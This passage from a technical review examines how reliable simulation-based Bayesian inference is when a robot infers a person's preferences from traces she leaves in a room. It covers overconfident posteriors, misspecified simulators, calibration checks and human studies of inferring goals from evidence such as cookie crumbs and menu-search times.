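This is no longer true if Alice might be acting from habit. One explanation is that she has no habit and $w=3$, so she takes the easy detours 88 per cent of the time and the hard ones 50 per cent. Another is that she takes every detour 69 per cent of the time out of habit, however long it is. Both predict about 14 intact vases, so a count of 14 leaves the odds nearly even. The full record also shows which vases survived. If nine vases with easy detours and five with hard ones survived, the odds are about 7.5 to 1 in favour of care. If seven of each survived,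 they are about 7 to 1 in favour of habit. In both cases, a robot that keeps only the count gets a posterior that is too spread out and gives too little weight to the better explanation.

Researchers often train a neural network on simulated data to produce summaries. In simulations without habits, the count contains all the information about $w$, so recording which vases survived doesn't improve the network's performance in training. The network may therefore discard the evidence that would show the simulator is wrong.

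Keeping all the data avoids this but can require a lot of computation. Suppose that, at the correct parameter values, each of several independent summaries falls within the tolerance in one simulation out of ten. Five summaries will all fall within it in one simulation out of 100,000, and ten summaries in one out of ten billion. An ABC analyst must then run far more simulations or raise the tolerance. *Synthetic likelihood*, another method, assumes that the summaries follow a normal distribution at each parameter value and estimates that distribution's mean and covariance from repeated simulations. Kelly and colleagues report that it can work better than ABC when there are many summaries, but that the amount of simulation it needs can still grow with the square of their number.

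A household robot faces the same trade-off when it reduces a room to features. It needs at least as many summaries as unknown weights to recover the weights. Having more summaries than weights can also reveal that the simulator is wrong, because there may be no set of weights that reproduces them all.

### Posteriors that are too narrow

A correct simulator and good summaries do not guarantee a correct posterior, because the algorithm only approximates it. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured the quality of this approximation by its *expected coverage*:

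$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(\theta\in\Theta_{\hat p(\theta\mid x)}(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat p(\theta\mid x)$ is the approximate posterior and $\Theta(1-\alpha)$ is the smallest region containing $1-\alpha$ of its probability. To estimate the coverage, one draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the inference, and records whether the region contains the parameters. A method is overconfident if, for example, its 95 per cent regions contain the parameters only 80 per cent of the time, and *conservative* if they contain them 99 per cent of the time. Hermans and colleagues regard conservative errors as less harmful in science than overconfident ones, because a region that is too small can exclude the truth.

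The researchers tested seven algorithms, including neural posterior estimation and two forms of ABC, on seven problems that ranged from an artificial exercise to colliding black holes. They gave the algorithms between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Some of the algorithms train one network that can handle any observation, and the researchers checked these on at least 5,000 new simulated data sets. The others work on one observation at a time, so the researchers had to repeat the whole inference for each of 300 observations. Testing an algorithm of the first kind took about 200 days of processor time, while testing one of the second kind took about 2,800 days.

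Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with small simulation budgets, particularly for the algorithms that handle one observation at a time, even though several of these were designed to need fewer simulations. Some of them work in rounds and simulate mostly from parameter values that looked plausible in the previous round. If an early round wrongly excludes a value, later rounds may run too few simulations there to correct the mistake. Larger budgets did not always remove the overconfidence. ABC was sometimes overconfident even when it compared the complete data, because any tolerance above zero admits parameter values whose simulations do not exactly match the data.

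Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently raised coverage. Where the posteriors differ, their average is wider than a typical one of the five. Averaging made overconfidence less common but did not eliminate it.

Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, develops two further remedies. The first applies to *neural ratio estimation*, which trains a classifier to tell matched pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones. If $d(\theta,x)$ is the probability that the ideal classifier gives to a match, then

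$$\frac{d(\theta,x)}{1-d(\theta,x)}=\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)}$$

For one crossing, an intact vase and $w=3$, the ideal output is 0.605, so the ratio is 1.53 and the probability rises from the prior of 0.5 to 0.77, as before. *Balancing* adds a penalty in training unless the classifier's average outputs on matched pairs and on shuffled pairs add up to 1. Delaunoy proves that balanced classifiers are, on average, no more confident than the ideal one. The ideal classifier is itself balanced, so the penalty does not prevent training from reaching it with enough simulations. On six problems, balanced classifiers were conservative at every simulation budget. Their posteriors were less informative at small budgets, but the gap closed as the number of simulations grew.

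The second remedy is for simulators so slow that only a few runs are possible. Many different networks then fit the training data equally well, and relying on one of them ignores this uncertainty. A *Bayesian neural network* averages over many networks, weighted by how plausible each is. Delaunoy chose the starting distribution over networks so that, before any training, their average is the prior over the parameters. The posteriors were conservative or only slightly overconfident with as few as about ten simulations. The method could need orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary networks to reach the same precision, although giving the starting distribution less weight reduced this gap.

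Small simulation budgets are likely in reward inference. Deep RLSP has to train a new policy whenever the weights change, so simulating rooms for thousands of different weights would require training thousands of policies. One of the test problems resembles the robot's task. It simulates an epidemic on a grid, and the algorithm has to infer the infection and recovery rates from a single snapshot taken after a fixed time. The balanced classifiers were conservative on this problem, so inference from one state can have reliable coverage when the simulator is right.

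A robot can pass a coverage test without learning anything from the rooms it observes. Hermans and colleagues note that a method that always returns the prior has perfect coverage, so one also has to measure how much the posterior improves on the prior.

Coverage is also an average over simulated data sets. If 5 per cent of simulated rooms contain an intact vase, a method could exclude the true weight in all of those rooms, include it in all the others, and still have 95 per cent coverage. Delaunoy argues that a guarantee should ideally hold for the observation at hand, but thinks it may be unrealistic to expect this.

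The scale on which the designer expresses a reward also affects the result. In Delaunoy's example, the smallest 95 per cent region for a parameter $\theta$ runs from $-1.95$ to 1.95. Converting those ends to $e^\theta$ gives 0.14 and 7.02, but the smallest 95 per cent region for $e^\theta$ runs from 0.03 to 5.23. Because the two regions contain different values, a method can be conservative about a weight and overconfident about its logarithm.

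### Simulators that cannot match the data

Hermans and colleagues assumed throughout that the simulator was correct. When it is not, what matters for ABC is whether it can still reproduce the summaries. Let $b(\theta)$ be the expected summaries under the simulator and $b_\star$ those of the real data. The simulator is *compatible* with the data if $b(\theta)=b_\star$ for some $\theta$. It is incompatible if

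$$\epsilon^\star=\inf_\theta d(b_\star,b(\theta))>0$$

where $d$ is the distance that the analyst uses to compare summaries. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2019), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, prove that the ABC posterior then concentrates on the pseudo-true value

$$\theta_\star=\arg\min_\theta d(b_\star,b(\theta))$$

The theorem requires that different parameter values have different expected summaries and that the tolerance shrink towards $\epsilon^\star$ from above. If the tolerance falls well below $\epsilon^\star$, almost no simulations pass, and the posterior may not settle on $\theta_\star$. Every distance leads to the same value when the simulator is compatible, but the value usually depends on the distance when it is not.

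Return to the rooms with easy and hard detours, and to the indifferent Alice who takes the detour from habit at 80 per cent of her crossings. As in the worked calculation, a simulator without habits needs $w=2.76$ to match the share of intact vases with easy detours and $w=4.45$ to match the share with hard ones, so no weight matches both. With equal numbers of the two kinds of room, the robot's conclusion depends on how it compares them:

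| What the robot compares | Pseudo-true $w$ | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share of intact vases | 3.92 | 0 |
| The two shares, by the larger gap | 3.92 | 0.095 |
| The two shares, by Euclidean distance | 4.31 | 0.113 |
| The two shares, by the sum of the gaps | 4.45 | 0.115 |

The true weight is 0, so changing the distance only replaces one large error with another. Reducing the data to an overall share makes the simulator compatible but doesn't make the inferred weight more accurate.

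Frazier and colleagues use a simpler example to compare versions of ABC. The real data are 100 draws from a normal distribution with mean 1, and the analyst wants to infer the mean. The simulator assumes a variance of 1, while the true variance ranges from 0.5 to 5. The summaries are the sample mean and the sample variance. The analyst runs 25,000 simulations and keeps the 250 that come closest to the data.

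The pseudo-true mean is 1 whatever the true variance, since changing the mean can't reduce the mismatch in variance. But that mismatch makes ABC less sensitive to the mean. If the true variance is 1, a simulation with matching variance and a mean that is off by 0.3 is at a distance of 0.3 from the data. If the true variance is 3, the distance is $\sqrt{2^2+0.3^2}\approx2.02$, hardly more than the distance of 2 for a simulation with the right mean. Plain ABC therefore accepts a wider range of means. In the experiment, its estimate drifted slowly away from 1 as the true variance grew.

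*Regression adjustment* is a popular refinement of ABC. It fits a linear regression of the accepted parameters on their summaries and then moves each accepted value to where it would have been if its summaries had matched the data exactly:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta-\hat\beta^{\top}\big(S(x)-S(y)\big)$$

The adjustment sharpens the posterior when the simulator is right, but when the simulator is wrong, it extrapolates to summaries far from any simulation. In the normal example, the simulated variance carries no information about the mean, so its slope should be zero, but an estimate from 250 simulations will be slightly off. With a gap of 2 between the observed and simulated variances, a slope of 0.1 would move every value by 0.2, twice the standard deviation of the adjusted posterior. The adjusted estimate became unstable even at fairly small errors in the variance.

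Frazier and colleagues repeated the inference on 1,000 data sets for each of three variances. The table shows how often the 95 per cent regions contained the true mean.

| True variance | Plain ABC | Linear adjustment | Neural-network adjustment | Modified linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulator correct) | 98% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 42% | 71% |

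Plain ABC's regions lengthened from 0.47 to 0.62 as the variance rose from 1 to 3. Those from linear adjustment stayed at 0.38, which is about right for a variance of 1. At a variance of 3, a region of that length would contain the true mean about 73 per cent of the time if it were centred on the sample mean. Coverage fell to 46 per cent, so the unstable centre must be partly responsible. The modified version addresses this by replacing the observed summaries with ones simulated at plain ABC's estimate, so that the regression no longer extrapolates, but its regions are still too short.

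Dropping the sample variance from the summaries would have avoided nearly all of these problems. Frazier and colleagues warn that this is hard in practice, because an analyst rarely knows what is wrong with the simulator.

Kelly and colleagues gave the same data to four methods and found that they disagreed. Their simulator is a *moving-average* model, in which each value in a series is a random shock plus $\theta$ times the previous shock, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. The real series comes from a different process, in which the size of the fluctuations changes over time and neighbouring values are uncorrelated. The summaries are the variance of the series and the covariance of neighbouring values. Their expected values are

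$$b(\theta)=(1+\theta^2,\ \theta),\qquad b_\star\approx(0.0007,\ 0)$$

The simulator cannot produce a variance that small. The closest match in Euclidean distance is at $\theta=0$, which is a sensible answer because the real series has no correlation between neighbouring values.

ABC and neural posterior estimation gave estimates near 0. Synthetic likelihood gave a posterior with several peaks away from 0. *Neural likelihood estimation*, which trains a network to approximate the likelihood instead of the posterior, gave an estimate at the edge of the permitted range.

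The disagreement arises because synthetic likelihood measures the gap relative to how much the simulated summaries vary. Moving $\theta$ from 0 to 1 or $-1$ increases the absolute gap from 1 to about 2.2, but the summaries also vary more at those values. By the standard large-sample formulas for 100 observations, the gap is about 7.1 standard deviations at $\theta=0$ and 6.3 at either extreme, so the extremes look less improbable. Neural likelihood estimation behaves similarly here because the summaries are roughly normal. Kelly and colleagues say that the behaviour of the two neural methods under a wrong simulator is hard to predict, and that no theory yet covers it.

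Two robots could therefore visit the same rooms with the same wrong model of Alice and infer different preferences because they use different algorithms. Neural posterior estimation also has a risk similar to regression adjustment's when a real room is unlike any simulated one. Its success in the moving-average example is little evidence that it avoids this risk.

### Checking the algorithm and the simulator

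*Simulation-based calibration* is a check on the algorithm:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Run the inference and draw, say, 100 values from the approximate posterior.
3. Count how many of them lie below the value from step 1.
4. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the posterior is exact, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Too many counts near 0 and near 100 mean the posterior is too narrow, because the true value often falls outside it. When there are several parameters, one first combines them into a single number. Expected coverage is the special case where this number is the approximate posterior density.

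Delaunoy applied this check to a simulated feather, inferring the strength of gravity and the drag from the times the feather took to fall from three heights. With 1,000 simulated data sets, the check rejected three of four neural methods at the 1 per cent level. It rejected neural posterior estimation most strongly and did not reject neural ratio estimation. Yet neural posterior estimation gave the true parameters a higher density on average than neural ratio estimation did, so by that measure its posteriors were closer to the exact ones, despite failing the calibration test.

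Checks on the simulator have to use real data. The result of a posterior predictive check depends on which summaries the analyst compares. Suppose the robot fits $w=3.92$ to the overall share of intact vases. Its simulations then match that share exactly, so comparing only that share reveals no error. But the simulations predict that 94.9 per cent of vases with easy detours and 71.5 per cent of those with hard detours survive, when the real shares are 85.4 and 80.9 per cent.

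Frazier and colleagues propose two checks for ABC. The first lowers the tolerance in steps and plots the share of simulations that pass. With one parameter and a correct simulator, this share falls roughly in proportion to the tolerance. With an incompatible simulator, it drops sooner because few simulations can come closer than $\epsilon^\star$. In the normal example, the curve visibly bent once the true variance exceeded about 1.33.

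In the second check, the analyst runs both plain and regression-adjusted ABC and compares the difference between their estimates with the difference expected when the simulator is correct. When applied to posterior means, the check detected the wrong variance in 96 per cent of data sets when the true variance was 2 and in 99 per cent when it was 3. It needs no extra data, so a robot could run it on any room.

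Other tests compare distributions directly. Kelly and colleagues describe one by Schmitt and colleagues that uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The function $k$ is large when its two arguments are similar. Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent simulations, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent real observations. If real and simulated data have the same distribution, pairs across the two groups are on average as similar as pairs within them, and the result is zero. Analysts can use simulations to estimate how large the value can become by chance. For complicated data such as images of rooms, they can apply the test to summaries that a network has learned, but the test can then detect only differences that the summaries preserve. For example, if the network has reduced twenty rooms to a count of intact vases, the test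 cannot detect that the wrong vases survived.

### Repairing the inference

When a check fails, the best response is to improve the simulator. Several methods aim to give a usable answer without doing so. One family adds an error term to each summary:

$$S(y)=S(x)+\Gamma$$

The method infers $\Gamma$ together with the parameters, under a prior that favours values near zero but permits large ones. The error term for a summary stays close to its prior if the simulator can reproduce that summary, and otherwise accounts for the mismatch. In the moving-average example, adding such terms to synthetic likelihood moved the posterior to around $\theta=0$. The error term for the variance departed clearly from its prior, so the analyst could see that the simulator had got the variance wrong.

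Ward and colleagues, whose work Kelly and colleagues review, adapted this idea to neural posterior estimation. They assume each summary has either a very small error or a potentially large one. Their method estimates what the summaries would have been without the error and passes those estimates to the trained network. For each summary, it also gives a probability that the simulator fails to match it.

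Huang and colleagues instead train the summaries to avoid the mismatch. With $S_\psi$ as the network that computes the summaries, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid S_\psi(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(S_\psi(x),S_\psi(y)\big)$$

The first term rewards summaries that are informative about the parameters, and the second penalises summaries on which real and simulated data differ. A larger $\lambda$ improves the match but loses more information.

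Another approach makes the data count for less, which widens the posterior. Kelly and colleagues report that this has worked poorly for likelihoods estimated from simulations, because it changes the width of the posterior without moving its peak. The robot that visited 1,000 rooms and inferred a weight between 2.6 and 2.9 for an indifferent Alice would have the same problem. If each room counted for a hundredth as much, the interval would be about ten times as wide but would still exclude 0.

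The repairs succeed in the statistical examples because the error lies in something the analyst does not need. In the normal example, the sample mean is as good a guide as before, even though the variance is wrong. In the moving-average example, the model cannot match the variance of the series, but the covariance of neighbouring values still points to $\theta=0$. For a robot, the equivalent would be a simulator that gets the colour of the carpet wrong. A habit missing from the simulator is different because, as in the worked calculation, it distorts the robot's only evidence about $w$.

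### Errors that a false reward absorbs

Calibration tests draw their data from the simulator. If the simulator contains no habits, no simulated Alice has any, and an exact algorithm will have perfect coverage. It would also pass if the robot assumed five crossings when there was only one, or mistook a steel vase for porcelain. These tests can show that the algorithm correctly solves the designer's problem, but not that the problem describes Alice.

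Tests of mismatch do use real data, but they can only detect data that the simulator fails to reproduce. In rooms with a single kind of detour, the simulator without habits passes the maximum mean discrepancy test as easily as it passed the posterior predictive check. The error terms have no mismatch to correct, because the inferred weight already reproduces the habit's effect. Comparing plain with adjusted ABC does not help either, since both recover the same false weight.

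Rooms with two kinds of detour would expose the error, but correcting for the mismatch between simulations and observations could hide it again. Training summaries to match the simulations would favour the overall share of intact vases, which the simulator can reproduce, over the two separate shares, which it cannot. The simulations would then fit perfectly, and the robot would infer a weight of 3.92. Adding an error term could instead lead the robot to discount one of the two shares and infer a weight of about 2.76 or 4.45 from the other. For reward inference, it is therefore more useful to treat a mismatch as a reason to question the human model than to remove it automatically.

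Delaunoy describes a definition of misspecification by Wehenkel and colleagues that does cover such errors. Let $p^\star(x\mid\theta)$ be the real process that produces data from parameters. The simulator is misspecified if it leads to the wrong posterior:

$$\frac{p^\star(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p^\star(x)}\neq\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}$$

Like Skalse and Abate's definition, this one counts the simulator without habits as misspecified even where it fits perfectly.

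Applying this definition requires real data with known parameters. Wehenkel and colleagues assume the analyst can obtain some, perhaps by a more expensive procedure, and use them to correct the posterior. For the robot, these would be rooms left by people whose preferences it knows from another source. If people who do not care about vases leave 85 per cent of them intact, the robot can see that an intact vase is weak evidence of caring about vases, without knowing that habit is the reason.

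In physics, the expensive procedure might be a more precise measurement, but no instrument measures how much Alice dislikes broken vases. The robot could ask her, but it would need a model of how her answers relate to what she wants, and that model could be wrong too. The correction also assumes that the people in the labelled rooms behave like the people whose rooms the robot will later enter. If only unusually careful people agree to answer questions about their vases, the corrected posterior will be wrong for everyone else.

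## Studies of people: task times and physical traces

Alice can take several reasonable routes to work, and she prefers the scenery on some to the scenery on others. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski ask whether someone who knows only how long her commute took can infer anything about her preferences. The answer depends on whether the routes take different amounts of time. If the coast road takes 50 minutes and the motorway takes 30, a 50-minute commute is evidence that she likes the sea. If both take 40 minutes, the duration gives no evidence of which she prefers, even over many commutes.

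Durations are easy to record, so researchers can apply this kind of inference to real people.

### Three ways to calculate the likelihood

The exact method lists every path that could have produced an observed duration and adds up the paths' probabilities. It then multiplies these sums across all the commutes. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so this works only on small maps.

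The Monte Carlo method trains a simulated commuter with reward weights $\theta$, lets it make $M$ journeys, and uses them to estimate the likelihood of $N$ observed durations:

$$\hat L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(y_i\mid \xi_m)$$

Here $y_i$ is an observed duration and $\xi_m$ is a simulated journey. If 30 of 1,000 simulated journeys take 50 minutes, the estimated probability of a 50-minute commute is 0.03. The formula doesn't include the journeys' probabilities because the simulator already produces likely journeys more often. The method therefore needs only a program that can generate journeys. If any observed duration matches no simulated journey, the product becomes zero. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski avoid this by adding $1/M$ to each estimate.

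The ABC method also accepts near matches. It measures the discrepancy $d_\theta$ between simulated and observed durations and uses $P(d_\theta\le\epsilon)$ as the likelihood. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to the smallest discrepancy they expect any weights to achieve. This keeps the method working when no weights fit well, but the likelihood then doesn't show how poor the fit is. Under their formula, the best weights get a likelihood of one half whether the simulated commutes are off by one minute or by twenty.

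Both approximations require training a new policy for each set of weights tested. To test fewer sets, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fit a smooth surface to the results so far and use it to choose the next set.

### Recovering weights from step counts

They tested the three methods on a grid where a simulated traveller starts at the edge and heads for the centre. Some squares contain terrain such as swamp or forest, and entering one adds a penalty set by that terrain's weight. Every step adds a further penalty of 0.05, and one step in twenty goes in a random direction. The observer knows the map and the goal but sees only the starting square and the number of steps.

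On grids of 81 and 121 squares, the approximate methods recovered the weights about as well as the exact method. The differences over 30 repetitions were not statistically significant, and all three methods did better than random guesses. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski left out journeys of more than 12 steps, between 3 and 7 per cent of the total, to keep the exact calculation feasible. The approximate methods also worked on larger grids, where the exact method was too slow.

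In one example with two kinds of terrain, the true weights were $-0.33$ and $-0.67$. The step counts determined the ratio of the weights but left their scale uncertain, probably because the best route depends almost entirely on the ratio when terrain matters much more than distance. For example, taking four extra steps to avoid one square of the first terrain adds a penalty of 0.20 and avoids one of 0.33. If both weights were twice as large, the detour would avoid a penalty of 0.66, and the traveller would still take it. The step penalty does give the observer some idea of scale, since the traveller would stop taking this detour if the magnitude of the first weight fell below 0.20.

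In another run, the observer could identify both weights accurately, and in a third, neither. A single best estimate would look equally definite in all three cases, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski recommend calculating the whole posterior. The fitted travellers generally predicted the lengths of new journeys well, so an observer who checked only these predictions might not notice that the weights were uncertain.

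The simulated travellers followed the same rules as the model used to interpret them, so the grid test shows what step counts can reveal when that model is right.

### Searching a menu

For a test on real behaviour, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used Bailly and colleagues' recordings of people searching computer menus. Each person saw a label and then had to click the matching item in a menu of eight, or decide that it was not there.

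The model's simulated user chooses where to look next and loses reward for every millisecond spent. The user gains 10,000 for clicking the right item or for giving up when the item is absent, and loses 10,000 for giving up when it is present. The goal of being quick and correct is therefore built into the model. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski inferred three other quantities: how long each look lasts, how long it takes to select an item, and how likely the user is to recall the whole menu after the first look. The two durations affect how much reward the user loses, but none of the three quantities is a preference like Alice's preference for an intact vase.

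They fitted these parameters to the average and spread of the completion times, separately for menus with and without the target. The most probable values were 260 milliseconds for a look, 50 milliseconds for a selection, and an 80 per cent chance of recall.

The posterior also showed which parameters could offset one another. Longer looks slow a search and better recall speeds it up, so the data fit either short looks with poor recall or longer looks with better recall. Quicker selection could likewise offset longer looks. Recall and selection time were not significantly correlated, probably because better recall speeds up every search, while selection time matters only when there is something to select.

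| | Fitted model | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Time, target present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Time, target absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Eye movements, target present | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Eye movements, target absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski conclude that the model reproduced the general features of the data. The simulated task times closely match the observed ones, but the model's parameters were fitted to those times. The eye movements are a better test because they were not used in the fitting. Simulated users made 41 per cent more eye movements than real users when the target was present and 26 per cent fewer when it was absent.

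An earlier analysis of the same recordings helps explain the mismatch. In *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2017) report that the real looks lasted 420 milliseconds on average when the target was present, including the time to select it. The simulated users looked more often but more briefly, so their total times were nearly right. A posterior predictive check on completion times would have missed this error, because a few long looks can take as long as many short ones.

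### How the answer changes with the model

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues first fitted only the duration of a look, using the completion times from all menus together. The model predicted an average completion time of 0.93 seconds, close to the real average of 0.92. The inferred duration of 244 milliseconds was also plausible, since people's looks often last about that long when they read. But the predicted times for menus without the target were four to six times too long. The overall average hid this error because only a tenth of the searches used such menus.

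They then fitted the two kinds of menu separately and added components to the model one at a time.

| Model | Inferred duration of a look | Time, target absent | Time, target present | Looks, target absent | Looks, target present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 ms | 1,500 ms | 770 ms | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| With selection time | 170 ms | 1,300 ms | 1,000 ms | About 6 | About 3 |
| With recall as well | 290 ms | 570 ms | 980 ms | 1.8 | 2.1 |
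| With peripheral vision as well | 280 ms | 640 ms | 1,000 ms | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Real users | | 490 ms | 970 ms | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Different versions of the simulator, fitted to the same data, gave inferred durations of a look ranging from 170 to 290 milliseconds. In the last version, the inferred selection time was 290 milliseconds, almost six times the value that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski later obtained from a similar model. A parameter with a sensible name and value can still depend heavily on what else the simulator contains.

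The last version matched the number of looks almost exactly, even though the fitting procedure had not used that number. But the researchers had added peripheral vision because the original model predicted too many looks, and recall because some users gave up after one look. They had therefore already used the eye movements to design the model, so a fresh test would need new data.

When they trained the simulated user several times with the same settings, it learned different patterns of looking, probably because several strategies were almost equally good. So a likelihood based on one trained policy may depend partly on which strategy that training run found.

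They also fitted the model to five people individually, inferring each person's recall and peripheral vision. This improved the predictions for most of them. The exception was a person who looked more times when the target was absent than when it was present, perhaps out of unusual caution about giving up. The model gives everyone the same rewards for speed and accuracy, so it could represent caution only as weaker ability. Its recall estimate for this person was 54 per cent, the lowest of the five. If this person cared more about being right than the others did, the fit misrepresented a preference as poor memory.

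### Reading a pile of crumbs

People constantly make such inferences about one another. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) gives the example of an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a phone. A visitor might conclude that the receptionist is restless, has little to do and will be back soon. The paper proposes that people reconstruct what someone did and then infer why, much as RLSP does.

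In their first experiment, 40 people saw 23 plans of a small room. Each plan showed up to three doors, three corners where someone might have been heading, sometimes a few walls, and one pile of cookie crumbs. The participants rated how likely the person was to have come through each door and to be heading for each corner.

The researchers compared these ratings with a model that calculates the probability of the scene $s$ for each door $d$ and goal $g$:

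$$p(s\mid d,g)=\sum_t p(s\mid t)\,p(t\mid d,g)$$

The sum runs over all paths $t$. The factor $p(t\mid d,g)$ is higher for more efficient paths from the door to the goal. The person is equally likely to have dropped the crumbs at any point on the path, so $p(s\mid t)$ is one divided by the length of the path if the crumbs lie on it, and zero otherwise.

Suppose there is one door, and the crumbs lie on the only efficient path to corner A, which is 5 steps long. They also lie on half of the equally efficient paths to corner C, each 10 steps long. The probability of the scene is $1/5$ for A and $1/2\times1/10=1/20$ for C. If the two corners were equally likely beforehand, A is now four times as likely as C under the model.

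The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average ratings. The researchers also trained a statistical formula on the participants' own judgements, using only distances from the crumbs and the number of doors. Its correlation was 0.49, so people were not simply picking the nearest corner.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues then tested the idea in three other ways:

- **Earlier visits.** Another 160 people saw which doors or corners the same person had chosen on nine earlier visits. The correlation was 0.91, so people combined the crumbs with what they knew about the person.
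- **Drawn paths.** Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners on these paths had a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment. People drew inefficient paths more often than the model did.
- **One person or two.** Another 40 people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been in the room. The correlation fell to 0.76, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.43 to 0.91. The largest disagreements came in scenes where the model thought one answer probable but not certain.

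The last result is relevant to homes with several residents. Even when participants only had to count the people, the model predicted their judgements less well than when they knew there was just one person.

These averages are weaker evidence about any single observer. If 28 of 40 people are sure of corner A and 12 are sure of corner C, the average ratings are 0.7 and 0.3, which could match the model perfectly even though nobody was uncertain. In the drawing task, each person drew only one path, so the range of possibilities appeared only when the researchers combined the drawings. They interpret each drawing as a random sample from that person's posterior.

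### Unfinished tasks and mistaken beliefs

Chandra and colleagues used their method for tracing paths backwards to extend these findings to tasks with several stages. In one task, an agent must collect the right key to open a door and reach a gem. An observer who sees the agent beside the green key can infer that it wants the blue gem behind the green door, although the gem is still far away. In another, a fire alarm interrupts someone who is spelling a word with six lettered blocks. Observers judge from the blocks which word the person was spelling and which blocks the person had touched.

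The algorithm agreed well with people in the comparison that included these tasks, but Chandra and colleagues left out some positions in the key task because questions about them confused participants. For example, an agent that already has the key it needs has no reason to walk away from the doors. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how people interpret someone who wanders, forgets or changes their mind.

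Another demonstration, for which no human judgements were collected, shows how beliefs complicate the inference. A hungry student can see a Korean food truck, but a wall hides a Lebanese truck in a second parking spot. If a snapshot shows the student coming back round the wall towards the Korean truck, the algorithm infers that the student had hoped for Mexican food and found none. If the student is heading the other way, one snapshot cannot separate what the student wants from what the student believes. The student may dislike Korean food and be going to see what else there is, may know about the Lebanese truck and prefer it, or may wrongly expect a Mexican one.

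### What made these inferences possible

The experiments gave people most of the information they needed. In the first crumb study, participants read that someone had been in the room, that every door was equally likely, and that the person was going straight to one of three corners. The plan showed every wall. Identifying one of three equally likely corners takes at most 1.6 bits of information, and the position of a pile on a 49-square grid can carry up to 5.6 bits. In a real room, a person could have far more goals, and the observer would not have a list of them.

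Strong prior knowledge matters most when there is little behaviour to go on. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference (2024)* found that when people inferred a goal before seeing any actions, they considered whether it was achievable, or perhaps how complicated it would be to achieve. Once they had seen actions, this hardly mattered, and they relied mainly on the actions and to a lesser extent on their timing. A robot that finds only a finished room is closer to the first situation, so its inferences will depend more on its assumptions about which goals are plausible.

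Inference is also easier when agents have simple, distinct goals. *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a household in which an observer watches two agents step by step and must predict as early as possible which of them will, for example, turn on the laundry. When each agent always did its own chore, a simulation model that used only vision reached 60 per cent accuracy after seeing about 40 per cent of the evidence. When each agent did its own chore 60 per cent of the time and the other's 40 per cent, the model needed about 85 per cent of the evidence to reach the same accuracy.

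Familiar layouts made a large difference to the simulation models but not to people. The best model reached 80 per cent accuracy after seeing 58 per cent of the evidence in houses it had trained on, and 81 per cent in new ones. Two human experts, without such training, needed 48 per cent to reach the same accuracy. The comparison is rough because it includes only two people, but Jin and colleagues explain that the models struggled because what they had learned about the agents' behaviour did not carry over to new floor plans. A household robot would face the same problem in an unfamiliar home.

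An observer also has to know what traces an action leaves. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite studies of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators but do not react to a python's track as a sign that a python is near, even if they have seen pythons make such tracks. Understanding both animals and objects may not be enough if the observer cannot connect the two.

Even children can infer people's goals and knowledge from physical traces. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review research in which children looked at a picture of a dresser with some drawers open. The children could judge from the pattern of open drawers whether someone had been searching or just playing, and whether the person had known where to look. Children and adults also treat two identical designs as stronger evidence of copying when the design is inefficient, because two people are unlikely to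 come up with the same inefficiency independently.

### When people and models are wrong together

Most of these studies compare a model's answers with people's answers. Lopez-Brau and colleagues designed their scenes to produce different degrees of certainty and did not compare the answers with a record of where someone had gone. The model's answer is approximately correct under the rules participants were told, so the close match shows that people can reason well from given assumptions, but not that they make the right assumptions about real rooms.

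In the room with the vase, for instance, observers who did not know about Alice's habit might agree with a model that also left it out, and both would overestimate the probability that she cares. Psychologists who study how people judge personality from offices and bedrooms distinguish *cue utilisation*, how people turn what they see into a judgement, from *cue validity*, whether the judgement is accurate. Lopez-Brau and colleagues present their model as an account of cue utilisation.

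Testing how accurately people infer past events requires knowing what happened. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues asked 90 people which of two simulated housemates had fetched a snack or watched television. Participants saw the room before and afterwards, heard the sounds, or did both. They then moved a slider towards the housemate they suspected. A score of 100 meant certainty about the right housemate, and 50 meant complete uncertainty.

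People scored about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both. Some scenes were equally consistent with either housemate, so even a perfect observer would have scored well below 100. Although accuracy was modest, people's scores closely matched those of a model that simulated each housemate's possible paths, with a correlation of 0.87 across scenes and 0.96 when there was only visual evidence.

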